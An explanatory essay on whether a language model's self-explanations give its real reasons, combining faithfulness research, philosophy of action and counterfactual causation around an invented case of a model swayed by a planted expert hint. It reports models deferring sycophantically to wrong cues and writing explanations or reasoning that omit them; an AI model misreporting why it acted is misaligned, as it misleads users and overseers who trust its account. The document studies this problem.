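# What makes something the real reason a model acted

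## What is being asked when someone asks why a model did something?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. They often want to know why a model answered as it did, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the model, which will reply with a fluent explanation. Whether that explanation gives the real reason is an open problem in AI research. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers who study human action give the word "reason" several meanings, and the researchers who test models do not all have the same one in mind.

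### Text before the answer and text after it

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process (Bryn Mawr College course slides, 2025). Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so it is often fairer to describe a model's behaviour on a question as a rate. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the probabilities directly. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ended each prompt with the word "Answer:" and recorded how probable each option letter was as the next token.

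Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. The chain of thought is already part of the text when the model gets to its answer, so it can affect the answer. Changing the 13 to a 14 may well change the total.

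A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it produced an output, usually given afterwards when someone asks. An explanation given after the answer cannot have helped produce it. The model generates the explanation like any other text, from the question, the answer and the request to explain. It may still be accurate, as a person's recollection may be, but unless the model merely guesses well, something must link the explanation to whatever produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-explanation" for both kinds of text, but separate names help when working out what caused what.

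But written reasoning can come before an answer without being the reason for it. Barez and colleagues imagine adding to the triangle problem a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. A model might write several correct steps, then copy the 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the hint.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for what has gone wrong there are "plausible" and "faithful". An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. Both words were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg wrote *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020); they trace "faithful", in this sense, to 1985. But they found that many authors conflated the two ideas, and most later work takes the distinction from them.

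Either property can occur without the other. If engineers train a component to write explanations by showing it human-written examples, it will learn to produce what a person would have written, but nothing in that training ties its text to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system that "explains" its answers by highlighting words in the question. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. So neither users' success nor their approval is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. They add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter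 of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

They could not give a standard account of what an explanation has to be faithful to. They ask what a model's "reasoning process" is and how two such processes could be compared. There is still no standard account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation is a correct, simplified causal account of the model's computation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead ask that it help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An explanation could meet the second standard while getting the computation wrong.

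### Three kinds of reason

The question "why did she do it?" is imprecise in much the same way, but philosophers have had longer to work out what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three kinds of reason using the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. Othello has no normative reason to kill Desdemona, because she is innocent and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent takes to favour the action and acts on. Othello's is that Desdemona has been unfaithful, which he believes although it is false. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a motivating reason must also be a cause of the action,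 but this is disputed. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action happened, including facts the agent never considered. One such fact is that Othello *believes* Desdemona unfaithful. When he decides to kill her, he is thinking about what she has done, not about his own belief. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds his jealousy, which helps to explain the killing although it is not the consideration he acts on.

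One consideration can play more than one of these parts. If a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, that fact both favours the tax and is her reason for introducing it. If she does it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the fact about obesity still favours the tax, but it is not why she acted. A public statement that mentioned only obesity would then mislead people about why she acted, even if every sentence in it were true.

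### One wrong answer, four explanations

To test whether a model's explanation leaves something out, researchers need to know one cause of the answer in advance, so they add a cue to the prompt. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, put a multiple-choice question to a model twice, once on its own and once with a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X is wrong. The question, the options and their order stay the same. If the model answers correctly without the added sentence and switches to X with it, the sentence is the most likely cause. Two controls help to rule out other causes. Ravikiran and Vohra tried a filler sentence of similar length, and Yao and colleagues tried a sentence that names an option without endorsing it.

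That shows only that the cue changes the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) also checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the cue. He planted six kinds of hint in 498 questions and examined the runs in which a hint had changed the answer. How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint varied a great deal between models and between hints.

A fictitious case, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see what such a test can and cannot settle. The question is which organ makes most of the hormone erythropoietin in a healthy adult. The right answer is the kidneys. Option B, the liver, is wrong. Researchers run the question many times in each of four versions:

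| What the prompt contains | How often the model picks B |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 20% |
| The question and a note that an expert chose B | 85% |
| The question and a remark by the user that B looks right | 60% |
| The question, the note and the remark | 90% |

Suppose both cues are present, the model picks B, and the user asks why. The model replies that the liver makes many of the proteins in blood, is the main source of erythropoietin before birth, and still makes some of it in adults. All of this is true, but the reply mentions neither the note nor the remark.

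The table suggests that the model chose B because of the cues, above all the note, which on its own raises the rate from 20% to 85%. Similar shifts occur in real models. Ravikiran and Vohra found that the expert sentence drew GPT-5.4 away from a correct answer in 17% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in 66%. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so the note is more than an explanatory reason of the kind a bias would be. As Ravikiran and Vohra point out about a related cue, a source described as 90% reliable gives the model potential evidence, even though the experimenters know that the answer is wrong. A student who deferred to an expert might say so without embarrassment. The model's reply is therefore odd because it omits the note, not because the note influenced the answer.

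Someone who builds models may instead want to know what happened inside the model. A model processes its prompt as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) studied the activations for two cues much like these: a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source", and a remark endorsing the same answer from a user who claims expertise. They identified a pattern for each cue and then removed one pattern at a time. In the model Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with the wrong source by about 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. So in Qwen3.5, the same wrong answer had partly different internal causes, depending on who had endorsed it. The effects did not separate as cleanly in another model,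 OLMo-2.

A model's explanation of its own behavior can miss this level entirely. Barez and colleagues recount a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by something like looking up the sum of two numbers of roughly that size. When users ask how it got the answer, it describes adding the digits and carrying the one.

The facts about the liver could also be the reason the model chose B. They are weak normative reasons for B, outweighed by the kidneys' far greater output. They may also have influenced the choice, since the model picks B in a fifth of runs without any cue, and something must explain those runs. But the reply doesn't prove that they did. Calling them the model's motivating reasons would assume that the model acted on them and that a model can have motivating reasons.

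The question can also be about the training that made the model defer. Training usually starts with predicting large amounts of text (pre-training), goes on to sample instructions and responses, and ends with preference training, which rewards the replies people like. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how human raters' preferences can teach a model that agreement is good, and OpenAI has written that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have helped to make one ChatGPT update sycophantic. Measurements taken at each stage of training suggest that sycophancy starts earlier. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models and found that their sycophancy scores before preference training were already at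 least 92% of the scores after it. Yao and colleagues found that the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects arises mostly after pre-training, but that every purely pre-trained model they tested already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. The note in the erythropoietin case is a claim in the prompt, so the model's deference to it more likely comes from pre-training.

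All four answers can be true of the same B. Training left the model liable to follow notes from experts, this note triggered that tendency, the activations carried the effect, and the facts about the liver may have helped. Each answers a different question. Mayne and colleagues illustrate their standard with a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age but get different verdicts, so a faithful explanation should mention age. The reply about the liver fails by that standard because it omits what makes the largest difference, but it is an acceptable answer to "what is there to be said for B?"

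### What the user does next

A person who relies on the answer will act differently depending on which of these the explanation gives her. If she learns that the note influenced the model's answer, she can delete the note and ask again, or find out who the expert was. If she learns that the model generally defers to experts, she has reason to doubt its other answers whenever an expert's name appears in the prompt. If the explanation gives only facts about the liver, she will check them in a textbook and find that they are all true. She may also treat the model's answer as a second opinion. If she has read the note herself, she will think that the expert and the model agree for separate reasons. But the model may only be repeating the expert, in which case she has counted one piece of evidence twice.

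Jacovi and Goldberg considered a more serious case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. Its plausibility does not help the judge notice that it is unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

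Researchers make the judge's assumption too. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had GPT-4o sort them by their claims about it. In 217 of them, the main method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of what the model computes. This was the case for 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

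## Is the reason someone acted a cause of the action?

Researchers who add a note to a prompt and see the answer change have found a cause of the answer. Before they can call it the model's reason, they need an account of how reasons relate to causes. Philosophers have argued about that relation in human action since the 1950s. When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that a reason for acting could not be a cause of anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". Those contemporaries would have denied that this sentence cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did most to overturn that consensus, and many philosophers now regard the causal view as obvious.

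### Reasons that make sense of an action

The older view draws heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) identifies intentional actions as those about which we can ask "Why?" in the sense that seeks a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply when the person did not know what she was doing. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines someone spraying grass killer on his lawn, believing it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, he can only reply that he didn't know he was. The question also doesn't apply to the jerk a person's body sometimes makes as they fall asleep.

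Some answers that begin with "because" do not give a reason. One of Anscombe's examples is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled". In her terms, this answer reports a mental cause, which is something the person saw, heard, felt or thought that led to the act. Motives are different. A man who says "I killed him because he killed my brother" presents the killing as a return for a harm, and ideas of good and harm play no such part in being startled. Someone who says an act was done out of friendship is asking others to see it in a certain light. Anscombe concluded that "a motive is not a cause at all", but she admitted that the line between a mental cause and a reason is not always sharp, as in "I put it down because he told me to".

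A. I. Melden argued in *Free Action* (1961) that a motive could not be a cause. His arguments and others like them are called the logical connection argument, but Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, found several distinct arguments that both sides had treated as one. One concerns a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden held that giving the driver's motive describes more fully what he was doing, which was telling other drivers that he was about to turn. On this view there is only one event, described in two ways, whereas a cause and its effect have to be two events.

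Another version starts from David Hume's requirement that a cause and its effect be distinct, so that we can conceive of either without the other. A spark and an explosion meet this requirement, but a desire to raise one's arm and the raising of the arm seem not to, because nobody can say which desire it is without mentioning the raising of the arm. Melden inferred that the desire and the action are connected logically and therefore not causally. He argued similarly about acts of will. If all we can say about an act of will is that it produces a muscle movement, then "the act of will caused the movement" means only "the thing that produced the movement produced it".

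Two more arguments did not depend on logical ties. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré pointed out that saying a man did something because of a threat does not imply that he would do it again under the same threat, whereas ordinary causal claims do seem to imply generalisations. Others observed that people know their own reasons without gathering evidence, but need evidence to find out about causes.

### Davidson's challenge

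Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1963 paper along with later essays, some of which revise it. Davidson agreed with his opponents that a reason shows us what the agent saw in the action. To make this precise, he defined a primary reason as a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, tastes and passing urges, and someone can have one without judging the action worthwhile. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea, even when he gives in.

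A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action under different descriptions. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but it is not his reason for alerting the prowler, because he did not know he was doing that.

Anscombe would have accepted much of this. The disagreement begins with Davidson's observation that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet do it for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, slightly expanded here. A woman hoovers early in the morning. She knows that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour. She sees both as reasons to hoover, but only the lack of time moves her. The wish to annoy him would have made her hoovering just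 as intelligible. She had that wish in mind when she switched the machine on, and hoovering was a way to satisfy it. So why is it false that she hoovered because it would annoy him?

Fitting the action into a larger pattern does not show which reason the person acted on, since the hoovering fits both patterns. Davidson makes the same objection to Melden's account of the driver. The man knows that a turn is coming, that he ought to signal and how to do it, and he raises his arm. All of that could be true even if he raised it to wave to a friend. Davidson proposes that, of the reasons a person had for an action, the one they acted on is the one that caused it.

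Davidson's argument is more a challenge than a proof. He claims only that, without a satisfactory alternative, the causal account is the best available explanation of the connection between reasons and actions, which Stuart Hampshire had called "altogether mysterious". His opponents believed they had shown that the causal account could not be right, so he spends much of the paper on their arguments.

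Davidson replies to the point about redescription that we often describe events in terms of their causes. Saying that an injured man was burned tells us what injured him, and the burning was still a cause. He thinks the argument from logical ties fails because logical relations depend on how we describe events and causal relations do not. Suppose A caused B. Then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Cam, who defends a theory like Davidson's, thinks Davidson failed to refute one view on which a desire does logically imply the action. On that view, wanting something simply is being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. But Cam holds that this does not rescue the argument, because causes and effects need not have the independent descriptions that Melden demanded.

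Davidson points out that anyone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, though hardly anyone could state a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it need not use the words "rock" and "window". Similarly, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody looks for a law that links events by the pages they are reported on. The law that covers a reason and an action may likewise use only neurological or physical terms.

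His reply about self-knowledge matters most for self-explanation. He agrees that people seldom need evidence about their own reasons, but says they can still get them wrong, particularly when they have two and like only one of them. Suppose you poison Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. You may sincerely say that you did it to save him pain and be wrong. If reasons are causes, this mistake is easy to understand, because you are wrong about which motive caused you to poison him.

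### The climber

In easy cases, causation distinguishes the reasons someone acted on from reasons he merely had. Suppose a cook wants a tastier stew and believes that sage would improve it, but the sage goes in because someone bumps his hand. The cook's reasons didn't cause the movement, so he did not act on them. Davidson's "Freedom to Act" (1973) describes a harder case. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally.

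The climber has both parts of a primary reason, and they cause him to do what they gave him reason to do. Yet he did not let go for that reason, so being caused by one's reasons is not enough for acting on them. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, and they usually respond that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way". It is hard to explain what the right way is without simply saying that it is the way reasons cause actions when people act for them.

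David Armstrong made one attempt, in response to Daniel Bennett's case of a chain that goes wrong outside the agent's body. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's plan. This killer expected the bullet to hit the man, and his plan did not include the pigs. Davidson was unsure whether the proposal handled the pig case, but he was sure that it does not help with the climber, whose chain goes wrong before any action begins. If we add that the want and the belief must first produce a further want, to loosen his hold, we still need to know how they produced that want and how it loosened his grip, since nerves could have done either.

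In a footnote to his 1963 paper, Davidson was optimistic that the conditions for intentional action could be stated in full. Ten years later he despaired of stating them, and he thought he knew why. A full statement would list conditions under which a certain action always follows. That would be a law of behaviour, and the word "cause" would no longer be needed. In this area, he wrote, "unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance". But he also argued that no strict laws connect what people believe and want with what happens physically, so he did not expect anyone to find a law that would replace the word.

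Later causalists have been more hopeful. Some require control. A climber who lets go on purpose can open his fingers slowly, or wait until the other man finds a ledge, but a climber who slips from nerves has no such control. So perhaps attitudes cause an action in the right way when the details of the movement depend on the details of what the agent intends. However, that dependence could itself come about in a strange way, for instance if a second person reads the agent's intentions and moves his limbs to match. Other causalists, among whom Singh names Ralph Wedgwood, John Hyman and Errol Lord, appeal to dispositions. Roughly, they hold that people have a disposition to do what they take their reasons to support, and that acting for a reason exercises it. The climber's slip exercises only a tendency to lose one's grip when nervous. But dispositions can also produce their typical effects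 in odd ways, so the same problem arises for this view.

Singh thinks causalists have struggled to find a satisfying solution, and that seems fair. But the climber is a counterexample only to the claim that causation is enough. It does not affect the claim that causation is necessary, which is what the hoovering case was supposed to show.

### Explanation without causation

Anscombe thought it was hopeless to search for the right way for attitudes to cause an action. In a later essay, which Singh quotes, she wrote that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'". Whatever link a theorist found between the attitudes and the act, one could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end.

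On Singh's reading, Anscombe's view is that the reason is part of the action's structure and not something separate that comes before it. If I wave my hand to get your attention, this is my end because, in waving, I understand myself as getting your attention. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each step gives the reason for the one before it. On this view, no causal link connects reason and action, so the account avoids the problem of causal links that go wrong. Singh notes, however, that Sarah Paul has argued that accounts like this face an analogous problem.

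This answers Davidson's challenge. The woman hoovered because she was short of time if that was how she understood what she was doing. But then it is hard to see how she could be mistaken about it. Singh concludes that Anscombe must deny that people can be wrong about the reasons they acted for. On her view, evidence that an unnoticed motive moved someone would be evidence only of a mental cause. Even when psychoanalysis persuades a patient to accept something as his reason, he has not discovered the reason he had. Most philosophers now disagree, partly because of experiments in which people gave confident but apparently wrong explanations of their behaviour. If Anscombe were right, a sincere self-explanation could leave out causes, but it could not be wrong about the agent's reasons, except perhaps through a lapse of memory, and no experiment could correct it about them.

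Carl Ginet, another non-causalist, thinks a person's reason for acting depends on an intention that accompanies the action. While she hoovers, the woman intends by this hoovering to get the house clean in time. She may also want to annoy the neighbour without intending this hoovering to annoy him. For Ginet, that makes getting the house clean her reason for hoovering, and annoying the neighbour not, even if the intention causes nothing. Alfred Mele, a causalist, objects that if the brain state underlying the intention had no influence on what her arms did, it is unclear how the intention could explain why she hoovered.

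Scott Sehon defends a teleological account, on which an explanation of the form "she did it in order to..." identifies what the behaviour was directed at and does not reduce to a causal claim. We find the aim by asking which one would make the most sense of what the person does, including what she would do if circumstances changed. Mele challenges accounts of this kind with an imagined case. A man sets out to climb a ladder, but Martians cut the connection between his brain and his muscles and move his body up the ladder themselves, exactly as he had planned. The movements fit his aim perfectly, yet he doesn't seem to be climbing in order to achieve it. A teleologist can reply that they fit only by luck, since the body would have gone wherever the Martians liked. This is a good reply, but it relies on the idea that a person's movements should depend on his aims, and causalists will say that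 this dependence is the causation they meant. The case is also a problem for causalists. If the Martians read the man's plans and always carry them out faithfully, his movements do depend causally on his aims, and causalists again have to say that the causation happens in the wrong way.

Neither side has a complete account. Causalists can explain what separates the reason that moved the woman from the one that did not, but they cannot fully explain what went wrong with the climber. Non-causalists have less trouble with the climber, because he did not intend to let go or understand himself to be doing so. They have more trouble showing how an understanding or an intention that made no difference to what someone did could explain why she did it.

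### Mental states or facts

None of this settles what sort of thing a reason is. Davidson's primary reasons consist of mental states, and philosophers call the view that motivating reasons are mental states psychologism. Psychologism is a separate claim from causalism, though according to Singh almost everyone who accepts psychologism is also a causalist. In their 2024 revision of the Stanford entry, Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way report that psychologism dominated until about the turn of the century and is now a minority view.

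Jonathan Dancy's "normative constraint" is one of the main arguments against it. Dancy holds that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could count in favour of the action. The fact that the sugar tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, but the minister's belief that it will does not. If her reasons for acting were always states of her mind, like this belief, she could never act for the reason that makes the tax a good idea.

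One solution is to say that reasons are facts about the agent's psychology, such as the fact that the minister believes the tax will work, since facts can count in favour of things. But people rarely act on facts of that kind. An exception is a man who goes to the doctor because he is convinced that the Security Services are pursuing him. His reason for going is that he believes this. If his reason were the pursuit itself, he would more likely hide.

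Susanne Mantel answers that the motivating reason need not be the normative reason, as long as the content of the mental state corresponds to it. Alvarez and Way find this ambiguous. If Mantel means that the content is the reason, her view meets Dancy's constraint but gives up psychologism, since what someone believes is not a mental state. If she means that the state itself is the reason, they do not see how this addresses Dancy's objection.

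Dancy's side also has difficulty explaining the actions of people who are wrong about the facts. Othello cannot have acted on the fact that Desdemona was unfaithful, because there was no such fact. Some philosophers say he acted on a merely apparent reason. Others say a false proposition can be a reason. This second view implies that a man's reason could be that a shop was about to close when it was not, a claim Peter Unger thought inconsistent.

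Much of this dispute is less urgent for testing explanations, because the two sides can be answering different questions. One is what Othello saw in favour of the killing, and the other is what explains it. Davidson himself observed that "It will soothe your nerves" explains why he pours someone a drink just as well as "I want to do something to soothe your nerves" does. A causalist can therefore accept that the reason is *what* the agent believes, and say that it affects the action through her believing it. On this view, the content of the belief has to matter to the result. If a belief with the right content caused the result only by making the agent's hands shake, that content would still not be her reason.

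### What a causal test has to show

So showing by causal means that a consideration was the agent's reason requires establishing three things. First, the consideration must have been present in the agent's mind. The woman cannot have hoovered to annoy her neighbour if he never crossed her mind. Second, it must have caused the action, unlike the thought of his annoyance in the original case, which was present but did not cause her to hoover. Third, it must have caused the action by way of what it counts in favour of. The climber's thought about the weight on the rope meets the first two conditions but not the third.

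A consideration can also favour an action in more than one way. Alvarez and Way discuss a person who runs into a burning house to help a trapped child, but only because he expects praise and a reward. The fact that the child was trapped moved him by counting in favour of going in, but it counted for him because it offered a chance of a reward, not because the child's life matters. If he later says "there was a child inside", he names the right fact but misleads about how it moved him.

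In the erythropoietin case, the rise from 20% to 85% shows that the expert's note in the prompt affects the model's answer, but not how. The model might choose B because the note is evidence for it, or merely because the note repeats the letter B. A control sentence that only names an option, like the one Yao and colleagues used, helps to tell these two explanations apart. Models also gave extra weight to a professor's claim, as one would expect if the claim works as evidence, although words like "professor" might have an effect of their own. A more direct test would keep the note and add that the expert had misread the question. The name, the title and the letter B would remain, but the note would no longer give much support to B. If the model still chose B in 85% of runs, the note would have to be working in some way other than as evidence.

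## Would the output have been different without the factor?

If reasons are causes, the expert's note was the model's reason for choosing B only if it caused that choice. An obvious test is whether the model would have chosen B without the note. David Lewis based his 1973 theory of causation on this kind of question, and James Woodward based his 2003 theory on the related question of what would happen to the answer if somebody changed the prompt from outside. The two theories usually give the same result for a spark and an explosion, but they differ for a language model, whose answer can change from one run to the next. Lewis's theory is about particular events, such as this one choice of B, whereas an experimenter who changes prompts measures how often B comes up.

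### Lewis's test

"We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," Lewis wrote, meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his definition. If c and e are distinct events that both happened, then e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have happened had c not happened. To decide what would have happened, Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which c does not happen and asks whether e happens in them. This dependence is enough for causation, but Lewis did not think it was required, because a backup cause could have produced e if c had not happened. The next section discusses this problem.

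Like Hume, Lewis requires a cause and its effect to be distinct events. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing part of a word does not cause you to write the word.

Lewis also holds the past fixed. Suppose a user already favoured the liver and went looking for an expert who agreed. The user's opinion came before the note, so on Lewis's account the user would still have held it, and still have added the remark, if there had been no note. He doesn't allow us to infer from the missing note that the user must not have favoured the liver and so would have left out the remark. For a prompt, this means deleting only the note.

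The test is easy to run at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. The output is then a function of the prompt, so running the edited prompt shows what the model would have written. Beckers (2025) remarks in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that everyone accepts this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that it is only approximately true, because computation on parallel hardware can introduce small numerical variations.

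### This answer or another draw

Now suppose the model samples its answers, and with the note in the prompt it picks B in 85% of runs. It picks B on one run, but when we delete the note and run it again, it picks the kidneys. That does not show that the note was responsible, because the model might have picked the kidneys on a second run with the note still there. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) give this as a reason why methods designed for older, deterministic classifiers do not carry over to language models, in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*.

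Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter clicks often enough in ten minutes, and someone turns a dial that makes the explosion more likely. If the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Lewis, who used a similar example, widened his definition to cover such cases: e causally depends on c if, without c, the *chance* of e would have been much less than it actually was. By this standard the note caused B, because without the note the chance of B would have been 20% instead of 85%. The definition gives no threshold for "much less". If the user's remark is also in the prompt, deleting the note lowers the chance of B from 90% to 60%, and it is unclear whether that is enough.

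This definition also gives the same verdict for every run in which the note was present and the model chose B. Many people will want to know whether a particular B would have come up anyway. We can't tell that from the rates, but we can use them to limit how many of the Bs depended on the note. Imagine 100 runs with the note, 85 of which end in B, and suppose there is a fact about what each would have given without the note. Twenty of the 100 would have given B. At least 5 of those 20 must be among the 85, because only 15 runs ended in something else, and at most all 20 are. So between 65 and 80 of the 85 Bs depended on the note, which is 76% to 94% of them.

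To find out about a particular run, we would have to know how the model's sampler turns probabilities into a choice. Beckers describes a simple kind. It lists the possible tokens in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to its probability, draws a number, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose the probabilities are these:

| | Kidneys | Liver (B) | Spleen |
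|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Without the note | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The number drawn is 0.15. If the liver comes first in the list, its stretch runs from 0 to 0.85 with the note and from 0 to 0.20 without it, so the model picks the liver either way and the note made no difference. If the order is kidneys, liver, spleen, the liver's stretch with the note runs from 0.10 to 0.95, so the model still picks the liver. But without the note, the kidneys' stretch runs from 0 to 0.70, so the model would have picked the kidneys. Nobody could tell these two samplers apart by running prompts, because any given answer is as likely from one as from the other, but whether the note made a difference on this run depends on which sampler was used.

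### Replaying the randomness

Two groups have proposed getting a definite answer by fixing the sampler's method and reusing its random numbers. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024), a model's reply gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new random numbers, the reply may thank the user for asking and return the question. If we keep the original sampling method and random numbers, the reply describes purple as the colour of lavender, which keeps the shape of the original. Restarting with the same random seed would not achieve this, because the edited input has a different number of tokens.

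Their sampler draws a separate random number u from a Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the largest log(probability) + u. This still selects each token with its assigned probability. The program stores the state of its random number generator at every step, so it can later recreate the same u's and combine them with the probabilities from an edited prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of sampler to study changes made inside a model, but works backwards from a finished text to the random numbers that could have produced it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the method to an AI agent acting in an environment, where the agent's random numbers are recorded but the environment's have to be inferred.

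If we delete the note in the erythropoietin case and replay the same randomness, 20 of every 85 Bs remain, or about 24%. Fresh runs without the note give B 20% of the time. The gap is small here, but *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced.

Beckers objects that this describes neither the models people use nor what people mean when they ask such questions. Computers do not really draw at random. They compute numbers that look random from a starting value, which might be the time of day. Taken literally, then, what a model would have said to a different prompt could depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this absurdity only by substituting a sampler of their own. Beckers prefers to treat each token as a truly random draw from the model's probabilities,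 and proves that on this reading

P(output would have been y\* | prompt was x, output was y, prompt had been x\*) = P(output is y\* | prompt is x\*).

The right-hand side no longer contains the output y. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, we can't use what the model actually wrote to infer what it would have written. We can run the new prompt to see what it might have written. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers argues more generally that some systems involving chance have no realistic underlying deterministic model, even in simple cases.

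The disagreement is partly about what the counterfactuals are for. The Gumbel sampler has a property called counterfactual stability. If a model chose A over B when their probabilities were 60% and 40%, and an edit makes them 70% and 30%, a replay will always give A again. Beckers grants that this is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples. But anyone trying to explain an answer wants to find small edits that change it, and a method biased towards the original answer makes them harder to find. Other samplers also have this property but give different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice mainly by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions.

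Beckers seems right that nothing about a model's answer should depend on such a choice, but fresh runs have their own drawback. Suppose we add a stray space to the prompt and all the probabilities stay the same. On Beckers's reading, a model that answered B with the space might not have done so without it, since 15% of fresh runs give something else. If that made the space a cause, every other irrelevant detail of the prompt would be a cause too. Replaying gives the sensible result that the answer would have stayed the same. To avoid the problem, someone who prefers fresh runs has to compare the *chance* of B with and without the space, as Lewis's wider definition does, and repeated runs measure that chance.

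### Setting a factor from outside

Woodward holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. An intervention sets X from outside, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with any other cause of Y. Adding a note to a prompt does not quite qualify as an intervention on expert endorsement, so the experiments described earlier needed control sentences.

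Lewis wanted to explain causation without presupposing it. Woodward's definition does presuppose it, because to intervene is to cause something. But his definition gives experimenters a procedure to follow, and it applies to a rate as easily as to a single event.

Judea Pearl's notation makes the comparison exact. P(B | do(note)) is the probability of B when someone puts the note in, whatever would otherwise have decided whether it was there. Without the user's remark, the effect of the note is

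P(B | do(note)) − P(B | do(no note)) = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65.

With the remark in the prompt throughout, the same subtraction gives 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

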